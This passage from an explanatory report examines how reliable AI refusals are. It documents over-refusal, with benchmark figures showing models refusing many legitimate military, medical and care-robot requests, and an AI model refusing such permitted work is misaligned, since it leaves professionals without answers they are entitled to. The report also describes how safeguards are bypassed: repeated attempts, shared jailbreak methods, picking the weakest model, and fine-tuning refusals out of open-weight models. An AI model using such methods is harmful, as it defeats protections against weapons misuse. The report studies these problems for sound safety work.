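A simple program can send 1,000 prompts. If a model's refusals have an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing on each prompt, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance reaches 50% after 693 prompts and 95% after about 3,000. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 prompts, refusals would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 times.

Honest users produce failures in the same way. If foreign customers ask 10,000 questions that the model ought to refuse, and it answers one in 1,000, the provider should expect about ten unlawful replies. This is the number of questions times the failure rate (*np*), and it holds whether or not the attempts are independent.

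The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. In the earlier example, where one question always gets through and the other 999 never do, a person who picks one at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of success. A person who tries 1,000 questions drawn at random from a much larger collection with the same proportions has a 63% chance.

An experiment with harmless questions suggests that real refusals behave partly like this. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 descriptions of 1,122 patients with rare diseases and asked for likely diagnoses. The model refused 1,115. When the researchers reworded the request for those cases, it refused 1,011 (90.7%) again. If every case had an independent 9.3% chance of getting an answer each time, 50 attempts would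 get answers for more than 99% of them. A single retry can't show whether that would happen. But refusals depended heavily on the kind of disease, so the model would probably have refused some cases however often anyone asked.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. People learn from each refusal, so a later attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. One person can also share a successful method with thousands of others, who can then all get through the same way. Anthropic pays vendors to watch forums and black markets for such methods. A provider can also reduce *n* by suspending accounts after repeated suspicious requests, although an attacker can open new ones.

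If a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in 100 and a separate detector misses one in 100, one in 10,000 will get past both only if their errors are independent. If both miss the same requests, one in 100 will still get through.

### Tests of layered detectors

The most detailed public results come from Anthropic, which calls its detectors "constitutional classifiers" because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first-generation detectors cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and added 23.7% to computing costs.

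*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four detector designs. The first has separate detectors for the user's prompt and the model's reply. The second reads the two together, which makes disguised exchanges easier to catch. The third adds a small detector that needs little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger detector.

The fourth replaces the cheap detector with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already calculated while writing. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. About 5.5% of exchanges score high enough to go to a separate detector, and the system then combines the two scores:

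final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × detector score

Paid testers tried to get each design to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused | Extra computing (first design = 100) |
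|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Joint detector | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and detector | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The refusal rate in the first row is below the 0.38% reported in 2025 because the researchers rebuilt that design and set it to flag less. The last design adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

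The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. If the last design were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts should have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation is rough because it treats attempts as independent, which they aren't. Better evidence of a gain is that testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding one technique that worked on all eight questions, while four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the first design did.

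Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the layers' mistakes overlap. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores matched a separate detector's less closely than two separate detectors' scores matched each other. The probe and a detector together stopped more attacks than either alone. The layers are therefore partly independent, but that does not justify multiplying their failure rates.

Paid testers may not be the most capable attackers. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found techniques that worked against the two-stage design on all the questions. Because an attack that extracts one detailed answer doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability, the table gives little indication of how often someone could get a single controlled paragraph. The detectors also screened for content about weapons of mass destruction, not for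 missile tolerances or patients' names.

Outside tests show large differences between companies. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, which found no general technique costing less than an estimated $14,000 for either model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke, and the costs across the four models differed by a factor of more than 100. AISI, the UK institute, found a similar spread over time. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier.

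A price of $14,000 would stop most curious individuals, but it is a small sum for a foreign intelligence service. An attacker can also choose the model with the weakest protections, which limits how much one company's strong protections help national security. Legally, though, each company is responsible only for its own exports.

### Legitimate questions that models refuse

A provider could lower its model's failure rate by making it refuse more, but soldiers, doctors and engineers would then lose answers they are entitled to. Estimates of how often this already happens depend heavily on which questions researchers ask.

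*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest refusal rates for military questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might treat as unsafe. Across 31 public models, outright refusals ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1%.

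The veterans chose questions because models were likely to refuse them, so these figures don't show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in a normal week. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unhelpful. They keep the questions private, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, and most models refused nothing. A multiple-choice answer is much less likely to look dangerous than an explanation of a tactic, and the questions had been checked for violent content that might set off a filter. Some models still refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently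 because of words like "engage". A model that handles travel forms perfectly could therefore refuse to answer an officer's urgent question.

Refusal rates on clinical tests vary just as much. In Okonkwo and colleagues' experiments, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20% of questions about research abstracts, and nearly all of the rare disease cases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 exam questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Fable 5 was also right on 96.6% of the exam questions it did answer.

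Most of these were probably not refusals by the model itself. The service usually returned an empty reply, which suggests that a detector had stopped the request before the model wrote anything. Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish the cause from outside, but Anthropic later gave a likely explanation. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on August 7, 2026, says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it considered the risk of the model helping with a biological weapon too great. By then, Anthropic had rewritten the detector's rules and retrained the detector, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked for ordinary users, and the company was building separate access for verified researchers.

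Other clinical tests found far fewer refusals. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. Opus 5's refusals included questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians about patient care. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, found overall refusal rates between 0 and 0.44% for four commercial models. GPT-4o had the highest rate. It refused no questions in English or German, but refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu.

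A model's average refusal rate can also hide differences between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at most 0.2% of the text questions in Okonkwo and colleagues' study. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on directing a care robot. Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions, compared with an average of 11.9% across all the models. A hospital that had tested the model only on exam questions would not expect it to refuse so many harmless instructions when connected to a robot.

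No published test appears to measure how often models refuse legitimate questions about nuclear energy, nuclear medicine or arms control. Anthropic's results for its nuclear detector cover the detector, not the model's own refusals.

### Claude Gov

Unnecessary refusals do more harm on a classified network, where an analyst can't switch to another company's website. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists fewer refusals of classified material as an improvement made in response to feedback from government customers, and says the models went through the same safety testing as the company's other models. The announcement gives no refusal rate for Claude Gov, or for ordinary Claude on the same material.

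The change makes sense for that setting. An analyst on an accredited Secret network has already passed a clearance check, and the network is authorised to hold the report. A model that refuses to summarise the report because it is marked "Secret" protects nothing. The analyst may still lack a need to know, but the model can't determine that from the report, so the access rules have to address it.

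On a public chatbot, the same classification heading means that something has gone wrong. The right response to a marked document therefore depends on which system the model is running on, and the operator has to tell it. A model trained to refuse marked documents everywhere would be useless to intelligence agencies, while one trained to accept them everywhere would summarise a stray Secret report on the public version without comment.

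### Refusing after a spill

When an employee pastes a paragraph classified Secret into a public chatbot, the spill has already happened by the time the model refuses, and the refusal doesn't delete the provider's copies. The same is true when a nurse pastes in a patient's note.

A refusal can still limit how far the material spreads. It avoids creating a summary that the employee might email to colleagues, and it can stop an agent from sending parts of the text to a search engine. The model could also tell the employee to report the spill to a security officer. Without that advice, the employee may assume that the refusal prevented any harm, or delete the chat and say nothing. Government security training generally teaches staff to report a spill at once and not to delete or forward the material, because investigators need to trace what was sent and where it went.

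To prevent the spill, a program has to check the text before it leaves the organisation. An employer could run a detector on the employee's computer or at the edge of its network. The detector would also fail sometimes, but when it worked, it would stop the text before it left.

### Rules on marked and leaked documents

Developers publish guidelines for how their models should behave, but no developer appears to have published a specific rule for documents that carry classification markings or come from a known leak. There also appears to be no public test of how models handle such documents. Developers may have unpublished training instructions for them, and models may behave consistently without a written rule.

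A good rule for refusing leaked documents would be hard to write. A historian or journalist who uploads one of the diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published and asks for a summary would normally be doing nothing unlawful, and a refusal would obstruct ordinary research. A State Department employee who uploads the same cable from an office computer may be breaking the department's rules, because a leak does not declassify a document. A new report from a source inside an agency is hard for a model to distinguish from an old cable, but sending it to the model's provider could expose the source.

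A reasonable rule might have the model point out the marking, explain that a cleared employee may have to report it, and help with material already widely published. If a document is unfamiliar and appears to be current, the model could decline to spread its contents further. The rule would still fail when someone has removed or forged the markings, and it would depend on the model recognising what is already public.

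Testing would be much easier than writing the rule. Researchers could give several models invented documents with realistic markings and vary only whether the operator describes the system as an accredited Secret network or a public chatbot. A model with a sensible policy would summarise the document in the first case and warn the user in the second. Existing studies of military refusals don't test this, because they prompt models with questions rather than marked files.

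### Open-weight models

A provider controls the refusals of a model it hosts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone who downloads them can change the model to refuse much less, so its refusals are not a guarantee. FitzGerald and colleagues made such a change to their company's military model, which is based on OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b. The share of the veterans' questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. The altered model still refused 29% of the questions.

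A private copy also runs without the developer's detectors and account checks, and the developer can't recall the weights if it later discovers a problem. The only lasting protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as the 2025 experiments on biological weapons did. Even then, whoever has the copy can give the model new documents to work from.

The same independence makes these models useful to a missile manufacturer or a hospital that wants to keep its files on its own machines. Neither relies on the model's refusals as a way to keep outsiders away from the data. An engineer who removed the refusals would get a model that answers more requests, but would still have no access to any drawing that the company's permissions had blocked.
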